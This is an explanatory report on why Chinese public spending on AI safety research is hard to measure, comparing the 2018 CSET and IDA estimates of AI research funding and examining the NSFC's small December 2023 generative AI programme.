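# How much the Chinese state spends on AI safety research, and why the figure is hard to establish

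## What would have to be counted, and where Chinese public research money comes from

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, for example by escaping their operators' control or helping someone build a weapon. Companies, charities and governments all pay for it. China's government is an obvious one to ask about because the country spends more on research and development (R&D) than any other except the United States, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026), and its 2017 national plan aims for global leadership in AI (Luong, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, 2024).

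No official figure is known. The national accounts classify science spending by type of research, with no separate category for AI, let alone AI safety. The money passes through grant programmes, investment funds, provinces, cities and institutes, which differ widely in what they disclose. Any estimate has to be built from these sources, and much of the result depends on decisions about what to count.

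### What counts as public spending on AI safety

Public funding here means money from central or local government budgets, which excludes company spending and private donations. State-owned firms are harder to classify because the government owns them and can pressure them. *A Brief Examination of Chinese Government Expenditures on Artificial Intelligence R&D* (Colvin, Liu and colleagues, 2020) treats them as companies, because an analyst would otherwise have to justify, firm by firm and probably payment by payment, what fraction of the money was the government's. That seems right, though it leaves out some money that the state directs in practice.

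"AI safety" can be defined in three ways, each broader than the last. The narrow definition covers alignment (getting a system to pursue what its developers intend), loss of control and severe misuse. The middle definition adds robustness (whether a system still works on unusual or hostile inputs), interpretability (finding out what goes on inside a model) and the general evaluation of models. The broad definition adds data security (keeping systems from leaking data) and content control (keeping them from producing forbidden text). A government concerned mostly with content control could spend heavily on AI safety under the broad definition and almost nothing under the narrow one.

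The total also depends on whether one counts announcements, commitments or outlays. An announcement is a sum made public, a commitment is a sum legally promised, and an outlay is what a government pays in a given year.

An invented grant shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a ministry announces 100 million yuan over five years for AI safety research at a university. The ministry commits 60 million of this, the city commits 20 million as co-funding (money that a local government, host institution or company adds to a central grant), and a partner company is to supply the last 20 million. Half of the work concerns data security and content filters, 40 percent concerns robustness, interpretability and evaluation, and 10 percent concerns alignment. The project starts slowly, so the ministry and the city together pay out only 10 million in the first year. If every yuan spreads over the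 work in the same proportions, the grant yields these figures:

| Million yuan | Broad | Middle | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced total, five years | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| Public money committed, five years | 80 | 40 | 8 |
| Public money committed, average per year | 16 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Public money paid out in the first year | 10 | 5 | 1 |

The largest figure is a hundred times the smallest, even though all of them were reported honestly and calculated correctly. If the city also lists its 20 million under its own programme, a careless count adds it to the ministry's 100 million, which already includes it, and gets 120 million.

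The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) adds a further difficulty because it means both "safety" and "security", and officials use it for matters that have nothing to do with AI safety. Liu, in *财政部:坚持把科技作为重点领域予以优先保障*, summarises a Ministry of Finance report in which money for manufacturing research programmes is supposed to raise the resilience and *anquan* of supply chains, where the word plainly means security. The context is often less clear when the subject is AI. A programme called 人工智能安全关键技术 (an invented but plausible title) could be "Key technologies for AI safety" and fund work on models that deceive their operators, or "Key technologies for AI security" and fund the defence of servers against hackers. A translator has to choose one, and readers of the translation may never learn that there was a choice. Only the project descriptions, where they exist, can show which is meant.

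### The national totals

The National Bureau of Statistics and the science and finance ministries add up government science spending once a year. The bureau's *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026) gives a total of 1,318.45 billion yuan for 2025, or about $196 billion at the exchange rate in Xinhua's report, up 4.4 percent from the year before. The central government accounted for 447.32 billion yuan of this (33.9 percent) and local governments for 871.12 billion (66.1 percent). The split hardly changed from 2024, when the central share was 33.2 percent, according to the bureau's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* (2025).

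These figures show actual spending. A statistician at the bureau explained in CCTV News' *2025年全国共投入研究与试验发展经费突破3.9万亿 保持稳定增长趋势* (2026) that the government figures come from final accounts. In March 2025, Zhu (2025) reported a plan to spend 1,246.4 billion yuan on the science line of the general public budget, the main government budget. Actual spending on that line was 1,206.2 billion, about 40 billion less than planned, according to Liu in *2025年科学技术支出12062亿元*. The communiqué's total is about 112 billion higher than this, very probably because it also includes science spending under other budget headings. The 2024 communiqué has a separate row for such spending, which was 8.9 percent of that year's total.

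The communiqué for 2025 also contains a much larger figure, 3,928.82 billion yuan, which covers all R&D in the country, whoever paid for it. Companies carried out 77.4 percent of that R&D, so the figure does not measure state spending. Government spending on "science and technology" also covers more than research. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, list the Ministry of Finance's headings, which include administration, social science, exchanges and the popularisation of science. In 2018 the three headings for research made up only a little over half of the total.

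Those three headings are basic research, applied research and experimental development, and they are the closest the accounts come to describing what the money is for. The bureau defines basic research as the pursuit of new knowledge with no particular use in view, applied research as the pursuit of knowledge for a specific aim, and experimental development as the use of existing knowledge to make new products and processes. It also breaks down R&D by who performs it, by industry and by region. The bureau uses these categories to measure R&D spending as a share of GDP (2.80 percent in 2025), how close the work is to the market, and how China compares with other countries, rather than to track spending on a subject such as AI safety.

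Spending on a single technology is spread across these categories. A mathematical result about how neural networks generalise would presumably count as basic research and a new content filter for a chatbot as experimental development, and each would be added into a total with work on vaccines and batteries. So the absence of a line for AI need not be a sign of secrecy. Acharya and Arnold point out that public budget documents in the United States usually lack the necessary detail too. To produce a figure for one technology, somebody has to go through the projects and classify them. Colvin and colleagues describe such an exercise for US federal computing research, which used eleven categories. For fiscal year 2020, the AI category contained $654.4 million, and the other ten contained a further $319.1 million of AI-focused money, about a third of the AI total.

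### The five channels of the 2014 reform

In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a reorganisation of research funding. According to Colvin and colleagues, the reform merged hundreds of overlapping and underperforming programmes into five channels. Not all public research money goes through these channels, but researchers and firms compete openly for the awards that do, so there should be some public record of them, though how much varies enormously.

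The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) leaves the best public record of its funding. It is the main central funder of basic research through competitive grants, with a budget of 42.8 billion yuan in 2023, according to Luong. It publishes calls for proposals, such as a December 2023 call for six projects on generative AI, and yearly accounts, most recently *2025 年度部门决算* (2026). Individual grants are also listed in Dimensions, a database of research grants, where Acharya and Arnold were able to search titles and abstracts and add up the value of the grants that matched.

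The National Key R&D Programs, or key programs, pay mainly for applied research. Luong notes that they absorbed two older schemes, the 973 Program for basic research and the 863 Program for high technology. The government distributes the money through open calls, each listing the sub-projects it wants done. The calls that Acharya and Arnold examined gave a planned sum for a whole program but not for individual sub-projects, so an analyst who finds a promising sub-project has to guess its funding. With no better basis for an estimate, Acharya and Arnold assumed that every sub-project within a program gets an equal share.

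Megaprojects are large national programmes that each concentrate on one strategic field. One, launched in 2018, is for "new-generation artificial intelligence" and involves universities, companies and research laboratories. Acharya and Arnold found the public data on megaproject spending too limited and uneven to work out what share went to AI. Some figures for individual projects are public, but Colvin and colleagues suspect that comprehensive data may not be.

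Guidance funds are state-seeded investment funds that buy stakes in companies, and Acharya and Arnold do not regard their spending as R&D in any meaningful sense. The public mostly sees a fund's target size. Luong explains that the government sets this target and puts in 20 to 30 percent of it, hoping that outside investors will supply the rest. Many of those investors are state-owned firms and state-run banks. A fund with a target of 10 billion yuan would hold 2 to 3 billion yuan of public money if it reached the target, and some funds may never reach it. Comprehensive figures on what the funds invest are as hard to find as those for megaprojects.

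The last channel, "bases and talents", supports laboratories and research teams. Acharya and Arnold call the public data on it scant. Its best-documented part is the State Key Laboratories, which probably received about 8.2 billion yuan in 2018, though it is unclear how the money was divided among them. Public money also reaches the private sector through this channel. Luong calculates that companies such as iFlytek and Huawei managed nearly 40 percent of the 469 known State Key Laboratories in July 2022.

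Colvin and colleagues concluded that only the NSFC and the key programs published enough for anyone to analyse their full portfolios. Together these made up roughly 10 percent of the about $60 billion that central and local governments spent on non-defence R&D in 2018. Defence research has no public budget. Some of this disclosure may have improved since 2020, but its unevenness matters for every estimate of AI spending, because the channels that publish little include most of the very large sums that make headlines.

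### Local governments and state-linked bodies

Local governments spend about two thirds of the public science money and also publish accounts. Shanghai's are probably close to the best available. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's *数看上海科技*, which covers 2025, reports city spending on science of 67.05 billion yuan. It also lists central funding won by institutions in the city, with 3.91 billion yuan from the NSFC for 5,484 projects, 2.16 billion for 81 projects under megaprojects, and 0.83 billion for 120 projects under the key programs. Together these come to 6.9 billion yuan, around a tenth of the city's figure, so a count of only the central programmes would miss most of the public science money in Shanghai.

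The city's own money is harder to follow. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's 2025 accounts (*2025 年度决算*) show 9.4 billion yuan of income from the general budget. The Shanghai government's *2025年科技创新计划专项资金分配结果* breaks down one dedicated fund for science and innovation, dividing 4.54 billion yuan among nine purposes. "Key core technologies" received 1.59 billion, basic and applied basic research 1.02 billion, and the building of "new-type R&D institutions" 832 million. None of the nine purposes is a specific technology, so money for AI safety could fall under almost any of them, or under none.

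Some central money also passes into local budgets. According to Liu's summary of the Ministry of Finance report, the central government set aside 6 billion yuan in 2025 to guide local science development. Such a transfer can appear both as a central appropriation and as local spending, so an analyst who adds up programmes from both levels has to check for double counting.

The money goes to universities, companies and state-linked bodies, meaning institutes, associations and networks that a government backs or directs but that are not government departments. These recipients also vary in how much they disclose. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organisation whose 2023 budget Luong puts at 170 billion yuan, publishes yearly accounts such as its *2025年度部门决算*. Newer bodies that matter more for AI safety, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China AI Safety and Development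 Association (CnAISDA), publish no safety budget.

Stable funding for research institutes may well grow. In September 2026 the newspaper Global Times reported that the science ministry had named AI among its priorities for 2026 to 2030, and that a vice minister had promised further increases in central funding for basic research, through a mix of competitive grants and stable, long-term support. Competitive grants usually have a public title, recipient and amount, while stable support tends to be part of an institute's general budget. If stable support becomes a larger part of the mix, lists of grants will capture a smaller share of state spending.

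## Two estimates of Chinese public AI research spending in 2018

The estimates of Chinese public spending with documented methods cover AI research as a whole, not AI safety research. Two of them, both for 2018, give enough detail for a reader to redo the arithmetic with other assumptions. Acharya and Arnold published one in December 2019 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Colvin and colleagues published the other two months later at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, part of the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit organisation that works for the US government.

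Acharya and Arnold estimated that the Chinese state spent $1.7 to 5.7 billion on civilian AI research in 2018, while Colvin and colleagues found $138 million. Both figures are dated, since they describe a year before ChatGPT existed. But anyone estimating spending on AI safety has to make the same choices with less data, and those choices greatly affect the result.

### Multiplying budget totals by a share

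Acharya and Arnold made a top-down estimate by multiplying official spending totals by the share they assumed went to AI. The Ministry of Finance reported 64.9 billion yuan of government spending on basic research in 2018, 175.7 billion on applied research and 196.0 billion on experimental development. Since these figures do not separate out AI, they picked a programme with public project descriptions to represent each kind of research, worked out how much of it was about AI, and assumed that the same proportion held for the whole category.

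For basic research, they used NSFC grants and measured the AI share in two ways. First, they searched the Dimensions database, covering $3.8 billion in grants that started in 2018, for twenty terms. These ranged from "artificial intelligence" and "deep learning" to older statistical methods such as "random forest" and "support vector machine". None refers to safety. They found 1,268 matching grants worth $118 million, or 3.1 percent of the money. This share could be too high, because several of the largest grants had little to do with AI when inspected. It could also be too low, because a relevant grant may contain none of the terms.

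The other measure came from the NSFC's own statistics. Its main funding stream for basic research, the general program, spent 11.15 billion yuan in 2018, of which the foundation classed 139 million as "AI" and 219 million as "automation". AI alone made up 1.2 percent of the program's spending, and the two together 3.2 percent. To check whether the NSFC was typical, Acharya and Arnold ran their search terms over all Chinese academic articles from 2018 and again got 3.2 percent. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the article search and the grant search used the same terms and so presumably missed the same work. Acharya and Arnold settled on 1 to 3 percent, or between 650 million and 2 billion yuan.

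Applied research and experimental development together accounted for 371.8 billion yuan. To estimate how much of this went to AI, Acharya and Arnold used the key programs. A database sponsored by the European Commission contained 40 calls for proposals issued between October 2018 and August 2019, with 13.6 billion yuan of planned spending and 594 sub-projects. Acharya and Arnold sorted the sub-projects by two standards. Under the generous standard, a sub-project counted as AI if its description, or its program's description, contained a word such as "intelligent", "smart", "robot" or "autonomous", and 85 qualified. Under the strict standard, it had to explicitly mention AI or intelligent systems, or include a term for an AI method, and 22 qualified. The strict search also included names of particular techniques, such as neural networks and reinforcement learning, but these produced no hits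 because the sub-project headlines did not specify a technique.

With the money of each program split equally among its sub-projects, the strict standard puts 3 percent of the funding in AI and the generous standard 13 percent. Acharya and Arnold rounded the upper figure down to 10 percent, because much of the money behind it was for robots, "smart" industry and "smart" infrastructure, where a good part would go on hardware. The whole calculation then looks like this, at 6.9 yuan to the dollar:

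| Type of research | Spending in 2018, billion yuan | Assumed AI share | AI research, billion yuan | AI research, dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 90–290 million |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 billion |
| All civilian research | 436.7 | | 11.7–39 | 1.7–5.7 billion |

Around 95 percent of the result comes from the second row. Changing the AI share of applied research and development by one percentage point would move the total by 3.7 billion yuan, or about $540 million. The same change in the basic research share would move it by less than $100 million. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the key programs, where the lower bound comes from 22 short descriptions, and very little on the NSFC, where the data are good.

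Another weakness is that the method counts each sub-project as either wholly AI or not AI at all. Most of the calls also date from after the year they are meant to represent, and they list proposed spending, while the ministry's totals are for money actually spent. The choice of official total matters much less. For 2017, the last year for which Acharya and Arnold had both sets of figures, the statistics bureau and the finance ministry differed by about 13 percent on public R&D, whereas the top of the estimated range is more than three times the bottom.

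A Dutch consultancy had compiled the names and descriptions of 230 State Key Laboratories, and fewer than 10 percent contained AI-related keywords. This rough check is consistent with the assumed shares, but it does not measure how much money the laboratories received.

Acharya and Arnold attach "low to moderate certainty" to their figure for basic research and "low certainty" to the much larger one for applied research and development. Adding defence research, for which they could only make a very uncertain guess, would raise the range to $2.0–8.4 billion. They warn against citing the component figures on their own, because these are inputs to an order-of-magnitude estimate. Citing the paper for the claim that "China spent $5.4 billion on applied AI research in 2018" would misuse it. They conclude, with low to moderate confidence, that public investment in AI research was on the order of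 a few billion dollars, and they are more confident that it was not tens of billions.

### Counting projects that pass four tests

IDA had a different aim, which was to find out whether Chinese and American spending could be compared at all. People had been comparing figures such as a $15 billion fund in the city of Tianjin with US federal research budgets. IDA's 2019 paper *A Tentative Framework for Examining US and Chinese Expenditures*, which laid out the method in advance, expressly rules out estimating a Chinese total. Colvin and colleagues therefore made a bottom-up count, which adds up individually identified grants and projects and leaves out whatever the records do not show.

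Spending had to meet four criteria to be counted. It had to come from the central government, because the American counterpart was federal money. It also had to be focused on AI, be for research and development, and be viable, meaning that the government was likely to provide the money. Viability had four grades. "Actual" money is on record as spent, "estimated" money is probably being spent in the current year, and "budgeted" money is in an established programme's plan for the coming year. "Aspirational" money has only been announced, and its source or time frame is doubtful.

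Colvin and colleagues based their test of AI focus on the definition behind the official US budget figures. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which reports federal spending on computing research, puts a project in its AI category only if none of its ten other categories principally covers it. New algorithms for processing language count as AI, and so do chips designed for neural networks. A robot goes under robotics even if it uses machine vision, and AI that helps to defend computer networks goes under cybersecurity. The AI category includes at least some safety research, such as work on how an attacker could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals. Colvin and colleagues turned this definition into working rules that include algorithms and chips optimised for AI, but exclude other hardware and applications to robotics and health care.

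The 2020 US budget request gives an idea of how much AI funding such a definition misses. About two thirds of the money requested for AI, $654.4 million, was in the AI category, and the other $319.1 million was outside it. A Chinese figure compiled by the same rules should be compared with the $654.4 million alone.

This is how the four Chinese funding channels did on the tests, with the sums that Colvin and colleagues examined and counted:

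| Channel | Central government? | AI? | Research? | Viable? | Examined, million dollars | Counted as AI, million dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3,250 | 32 |
| Key programs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3,325 | 24 |
| AI megaproject | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | 131 | 82 |
| Guidance funds | Partly | No | No | No | – | none |

The NSFC is the only channel that passed every test. Colvin and colleagues downloaded its public list of awards for seven funding programs, which together account for about 70 percent of its direct research funding. The download included 222 of the 231 AI projects listed for the general program in the foundation's annual report. They classified grants by the foundation's subject codes instead of keywords, and counted five codes as AI: AI foundations, machine learning, machine perception and pattern recognition, natural language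 processing, and knowledge representation. Grants under these codes received 210 million yuan ($32 million), about 1 percent of the money examined. A medical grant that uses machine learning would normally carry a medical code and not be counted, which is probably one reason this share is so much lower than the 3.1 percent from the keyword search.

NSFC grants cannot pay a senior researcher's salary, while grants from the US National Science Foundation can cover up to two months of it. Colvin and colleagues concluded that the $32 million can be compared with total US federal spending on AI, but not with the National Science Foundation's.

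The key programs took more judgement. Colvin and colleagues found award announcements for 62 programs with 1,216 projects, worth 21.98 billion yuan. The announcements gave the size of each award, so they didn't have to assume that every project got the same amount. A keyword search found 61 projects with a possible connection to AI, and after reading the descriptions they kept 11, worth 162 million yuan, or $24 million. Another 33 projects, worth 610 million yuan, belonged in other fields such as data management, networks and robotics. Many of the descriptions used words like "artificial intelligence" for work that involved little or no AI. The key programs only partly passed the first test because the documents often don't identify the sponsors, some of which may be local governments.

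The AI megaproject supplied the largest sum, but the evidence for that sum was the weakest. Its 2018 call had a budget of 870 million yuan for 16 research tasks, with no breakdown by task. Ten tasks fitted the US definition, and splitting the budget evenly across all 16 gives those ten about 540 million yuan, or $82 million. The other six, including work on robots and human-machine cooperation, did not fit the definition, although they were part of China's national AI programme.

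Colvin and colleagues also assumed that the budget covers the whole life of the projects. Projects under the megaproject are meant to last three to five years, so $82 million spread evenly would be $16 to 27 million a year. The $138 million total therefore combines one year's grants with a budget for several years, which makes up 59 percent of the total.

They call the $138 million a lower bound. For the reason just given, it may be too high for a single year, but the spending it omits is probably much larger than any excess. The count leaves out nearly all local spending, the stable funding of research institutes and public universities, the matching funds that recipients of central grants must often add, and the other 30 percent of the NSFC's direct grants. It also leaves out AI work within projects mainly about something else.

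### Why the results are so far apart

The bottom of the CSET range is 12 times the IDA figure, and the top is 41 times. The two teams knew of each other's work (Colvin had commented on a draft of the CSET paper), and they used many of the same kinds of documents. Most of the gap comes from two choices, whether to extrapolate and how strictly to classify. The table below separates the effects of these choices. Its lower left figure is a new calculation that applies Acharya and Arnold's formula to the shares Colvin and colleagues found, 1.0 percent for the NSFC and 0.7 percent for the key programs.

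| | Strict classification | Loose classification |
|---|---|---|
| Identified projects only | $138 million | $211–452 million |
| Shares applied to all civilian research | about $470 million | $1.7–5.7 billion |

Colvin and colleagues produced the upper right figure by adding up the projects that Acharya and Arnold had identified and the full budget of the AI megaproject, which Acharya and Arnold mention but did not use in their estimate. Extrapolation multiplies the result by 3 to 13 (down the columns) and loose classification multiplies it by 1.5 to 12 (across the rows), so neither alone explains the whole gap.

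Suppose a call includes a sub-project on an "intelligent control system for orchard robots". Even under CSET's strict standard, its entire budget would count as AI spending, because the standard accepts "intelligent" in combination with "system" or "control". Under the US definition, the project would be robotics and none of its budget would count. Both classifications are defensible. In most such projects, some fraction of the money presumably pays for AI research, but no public document states the fraction.

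The choice of test also affects how much AI safety research is counted. Research on whether a language model pursues the goals its developers intended would pass either test, provided that the description mentions AI. Research on whether a driverless car still recognises pedestrians in fog is robustness work, which the middle definition of AI safety includes. But the US rules class a self-contained driverless car as a robot, so an estimate of safety spending that started from a strict count of AI research would miss this work.

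Colvin and colleagues say the estimates for the key programs differ mainly because they read the project descriptions instead of relying on keywords. That probably explains most of the difference, but the samples also differ. One consists of awards from the 2018 funding round and the other of calls that ran until August 2019, and some of the later calls were for programs with a strong AI element, such as intelligent robots and smart cities. Colvin and colleagues consider the two NSFC estimates roughly equal, at about 1 percent. But they use only the other team's figures for the general program and omit the search in Dimensions, which covered $3.8 billion of grants and gave three times that share.

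A third count, by the consultancy Development Solutions Europe, had identified $237 million across the key programs, the NSFC and the AI megaproject, according to Colvin and colleagues. The sums were only rough because the consultancy wanted to show European researchers which Chinese funds they could apply for. Still, the total is in the same range as the others for identified projects, and far below the billions that extrapolation produces.

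The two teams mainly disagree about whether it is legitimate to extrapolate from the programs they studied to a national total. Colvin and colleagues object that the NSFC and the key programs make up only about a tenth of civilian public research spending, and that nobody is likely to analyze the rest in similar detail. Both teams also chose programs where they knew there was AI research, so that tenth may be unrepresentative. Colvin and colleagues conclude that any national estimate would be too uncertain for a credible comparison with US federal spending.

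This is a strong objection to the figure of a few billion dollars, because nothing in the data connects the AI share of the key programs with the AI share of, say, a provincial institute for crop research. The error could go in either direction. Extrapolating from programs known to fund AI would tend to make the estimate too high. But Colvin and colleagues think local governments may outspend the central government on AI research, because local officials win promotion by delivering on national goals. In that case, AI could make up a larger share of the spending missing from the data.

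The objection is much weaker against the claim that China was not spending tens of billions of dollars on AI research. Acharya and Arnold point out that all public research spending in the ministry's three categories came to about $63 billion in 2018. If tens of billions went to AI, then either AI received a hugely disproportionate share of this total, at a time when China was investing heavily in many technologies, or the government was greatly underreporting its research spending. They think underreporting is unlikely because the government was trying to raise research spending, which gave officials a reason to exaggerate it.

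Even if the visible tenth of the money is no guide to the rest, more than a third of the remainder would have to go to AI for the total to reach $20 billion. The broad keyword search, which also counted robots and smart infrastructure, found 13 percent in programmes known to include AI. One can therefore reject the extrapolation but keep the ceiling, which is enough to rule out some popular claims, including the often-repeated figure of $70 billion a year. The ceiling applies only to civilian research in the official accounts, not to state spending on data centres or shares in AI companies.

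### Estimates since 2020

Many of the later figures are much larger because they count those things. Fintech News Hong Kong reported a Bank of America forecast that capital expenditure on AI in China would reach 600 to 700 billion yuan in 2025, with as much as 400 billion from government. Tech Wire Asia (2025) gives the government part as $56 billion. This was a forecast of spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and computing equipment, not an estimate of research spending or a record of money spent. If the government did spend 400 billion yuan, much of it presumably came from outside the science line of the general public budget, since it would equal about a third of what Chinese governments spent on that line that year.

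A research team affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank, projected that AI spending in China would total about $220 billion in 2026, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). Of this, $160 billion is capital expenditure and $60 billion is the cost of training and running models. The projection includes spending by companies as well as the state, so it is not an estimate of public spending.

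Other estimates cover government venture capital, which buys shares in young companies. SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief on a 2024 working paper by the economists Beraja, Peng, Yang and Yuchtman, puts Chinese government funds' investments at $912 billion over a decade, with 23 percent going to AI firms. That is about $210 billion, or $21 billion a year. The working paper also gives a figure of $184 billion for 2000 to 2023. Analysts at the security company Recorded Future could not explain the discrepancy and considered the paper's method of identifying AI companies very broad. Either way, companies can spend the money on anything from research to office rent, and part of the funds' capital comes from outside investors.

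Only one of these later estimates is about public research spending. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) estimates with low confidence that China's central government spends "several billion USD" a year on research likely to be related to AI. It examines the NSFC's spending on AI and automation from 2018 to 2024, the research budgets of three AI-focused institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the planned funding of the AI megaproject in 2018 and from 2020 to 2022. It also reports that 2.4 billion yuan was budgeted for State Key Laboratories under the academy and the education ministry. If every laboratory received the same amount, 29 percent of this, or about 700 million yuan, would go to laboratories in information and communications technology.

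These sources resemble the ones used for 2018, but readers cannot trace how the total was calculated from them because Recorded Future provides its full assessment only to subscribers. The two estimates also cover different levels of government. "Several billion" in 2025 refers to the central government alone, whereas the "few billion" for 2018 included local governments, which provide most of China's public science money. If both are right, central spending must have grown considerably. But the analysts also describe a decline until about 2023, though they caution that data from some channels are missing. A broader definition of AI research may explain part of the difference.

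Recorded Future considers the Chinese sum roughly similar to civilian US federal spending on AI research. The 2025 US budget contained $2.8 billion for this, of which $1.955 billion (70 percent) was for "core" AI and the rest for AI work within other fields. The core share was close to the two thirds in the 2020 budget.

The science line of China's general public budget grew 45 percent between 2018 and 2025, from 832.7 billion yuan to 1,206.2 billion. If the three research headings grew at the same rate and the AI shares stayed the same, the CSET range would become roughly 17 to 56 billion yuan, or about $2.5 to 8 billion. But Acharya and Arnold's AI shares are probably too low for 2025. By their count, the NSFC's spending on AI-related grants had already about doubled between 2014 and 2018, well before the boom in generative AI.

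## National science foundation grants, the most visible part of the money

An analyst can search the NSFC's records for individual safety grants and add them up, rather than start from an estimate for AI research as a whole. The total covers only a small part of public research money, but readers can check every grant in it.

### What the foundation publishes

The public record of an NSFC grant lists its title, host institution, amount and years, often with an abstract. It does not show how the money is split among the project's topics, how much the foundation paid out each year, or what the host institution or a local government added. Applicants must give the foundation much more detail, including a technical plan and a budget table, but outsiders normally don't see it.

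The list of awards also leaves out rejected proposals. *2023年度国家自然科学基金项目申请、评审与资助工作综述* (郝, 杨 and colleagues, 2024) reports that the NSFC received 316,982 applications in 2023. In 2025 it approved about 12 percent of applications to its general program, according to Yicai Global's *China's Basic Research Funder to Back Nearly 70,000 Projects* (2026). A shortage of safety grants could therefore mean that reviewers turned such proposals down or that hardly anyone submitted one.

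In 2026 the foundation will fund more than 69,560 projects, about 31 percent more than in 2025. Yicai Global's growth figures imply roughly 26,000 grants under the general program and 36,000 under Category C of the Young Scientists Fund, which gives early-career researchers three years of support. These counts are a poor guide to spending. Luong reports a budget of 42.8 billion yuan for 2023, before this expansion, and if the budget has since grown more slowly than the number of projects, the average grant has shrunk.

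### The generative AI programme of December 2023

In January 2024 the online magazine Sixth Tone mentioned "a new grant program for generative AI safety and evaluation" announced the month before (*AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future*). This was almost certainly the NSFC programme "Basic research on generative AI" (生成式人工智能基础研究). The topics and timing match, and Luong also dates a call for six projects on generative AI to December 2023. But as its title suggests, the programme covered generative AI in general, and safety was only one part of it.

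In its call for applications, the NSFC planned six projects of 500,000 yuan each, to run from 1 March 2024 to 28 February 2025. The total was 3 million yuan, or a little over $400,000, over one year. Split by calendar year, that is about 2.5 million yuan in 2024 and 0.5 million in 2025. Hong Kong Baptist University invited its staff to apply through its institute in Shenzhen. Its notice gives the same award size and dates but not the number of projects, so the total can't be calculated from that notice alone.

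Applicants had to choose one of six research directions. Three have little to do with safety: more efficient model architectures, cheaper training and operation, and specialised models for fields such as finance and medicine. The fourth is "value and safety alignment", for which the NSFC wanted techniques that follow human values, work in new situations and withstand attack. The fifth is automatic evaluation of model outputs, where safety is one of six qualities to measure, alongside factual accuracy, usefulness, logic, following instructions and handling long documents. The sixth is how abilities such as step-by-step reasoning emerge in large models. It includes building tools to analyse them, which is close to interpretability.

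The NSFC did not promise one project per direction, but with six of each this is the natural assumption. If each project counts either wholly or not at all, the totals under the three definitions of AI safety are as follows, in million yuan:

| Research direction | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Efficient architectures | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
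| Efficient training and operation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Value and safety alignment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Automatic evaluation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Models for particular fields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Some of these entries are debatable. The NSFC also wanted the work on emergent abilities to make models better at reasoning, and a project that mainly did that would not be safety research. Excluding it would lower the middle total to 1 million. The narrow total is also uncertain, because the alignment direction could cover either a project that trains a model to refuse politically forbidden requests or one on models that deceive their operators, and only the second meets the narrow definition. The broad definition adds nothing here, because any work on content control would probably fall under the alignment and evaluation projects. Anyone who took Sixth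 Tone's description literally would count all 3 million yuan.

The whole programme equals about 0.007 percent of the NSFC's 2023 budget, and 1.4 percent of the 210 million yuan that Colvin and colleagues found under the foundation's AI codes for 2018. Each project would get about $70,000. That can support a small university team for a year, but it is far too little to train a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters, the size the NSFC mentions in the direction on efficient training.

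The programme looks better when judged only by the share of its money that goes to safety. In November 2023, several Chinese academics, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, signed an international call for a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety. In the NSFC programme, safety would receive a sixth of the money under the narrow definition and half under the middle one. If the NSFC divided all its AI funding this way, it would come close to what the signatories wanted, but there is no sign that it does.

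### What Concordia AI concluded

Shortly before the new programme, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety, concluded that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, whether through NSFC grants or through government plans and pilots. Sixth Tone reported this conclusion and left open whether the programme signalled a change. The programme is too small to count as a major investment. But Concordia AI's conclusion covers only major investments, so ordinary grants with other names could still be funding a fair amount of safety research.

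The statement is also nearly three years old and may not reflect the organisation's current view. In July 2026 the organisation announced a new edition of its report on the state of AI safety in China, and the contents page of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter lists "AI safety funding" among the topics of its 15 October 2026 brief.

ChinaTalk's more recent article, *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, also describes a shortage, but mostly of charitable funding. It says that independent AI safety work in China has "basically no money" because the rules for charities make it difficult to fund independent organisations, and that this leaves the government to lead. This suggests that Chinese university researchers have few alternatives to state grants, though it does not show that the state spends little. If researchers do have few alternatives, a list of public grants would reveal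 more about safety research in China than in a country where charities pay for much of it.

Researchers who cannot get a safety grant may do the work anyway. Fu Jie, a visiting scholar in Hong Kong who studied interpretability, told Sixth Tone that he spent less than 30 percent of his time on safety, partly because he could not get enough funding. He said that many researchers had volunteered their time. Salaries or grants for other research presumably cover some of that time, and a search for safety grants would miss that money.

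### Later calls

No direct successor to the 2023 programme is known. The nearest candidate is a special programme from November 2024. According to NYU Shanghai's *2024 NSFC Special Program “Frontier Exploration in Data Science and Artificial Intelligence”* (2024), the NSFC justified it by citing problems in Chinese AI research, including incomplete evaluation systems and inadequate governance and safety frameworks, but also high costs, scarce data and a lack of groundbreaking results. This list comes from the introduction to the call and is weak evidence of how the money is spent, so none of the programme's funding should be counted until someone has read the descriptions of the funded projects.

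Another call from 2024 shows how easily a keyword can mislead. In *2024年度国家自然科学基金委员会管理科学部专项项目指南* (2024), NSFC's management science department offered about five grants of about 2 million yuan each for research on business administration in the age of generative AI, including product development and personalised marketing. The grants run for four years, from January 2025 to December 2028, so the programme is worth about 10 million yuan in total, or 2.5 million a year. A search for "generative AI" would find this programme and the one from December 2023, together worth 13 million yuan, which is 26 times the 500,000 yuan for the one project on alignment.

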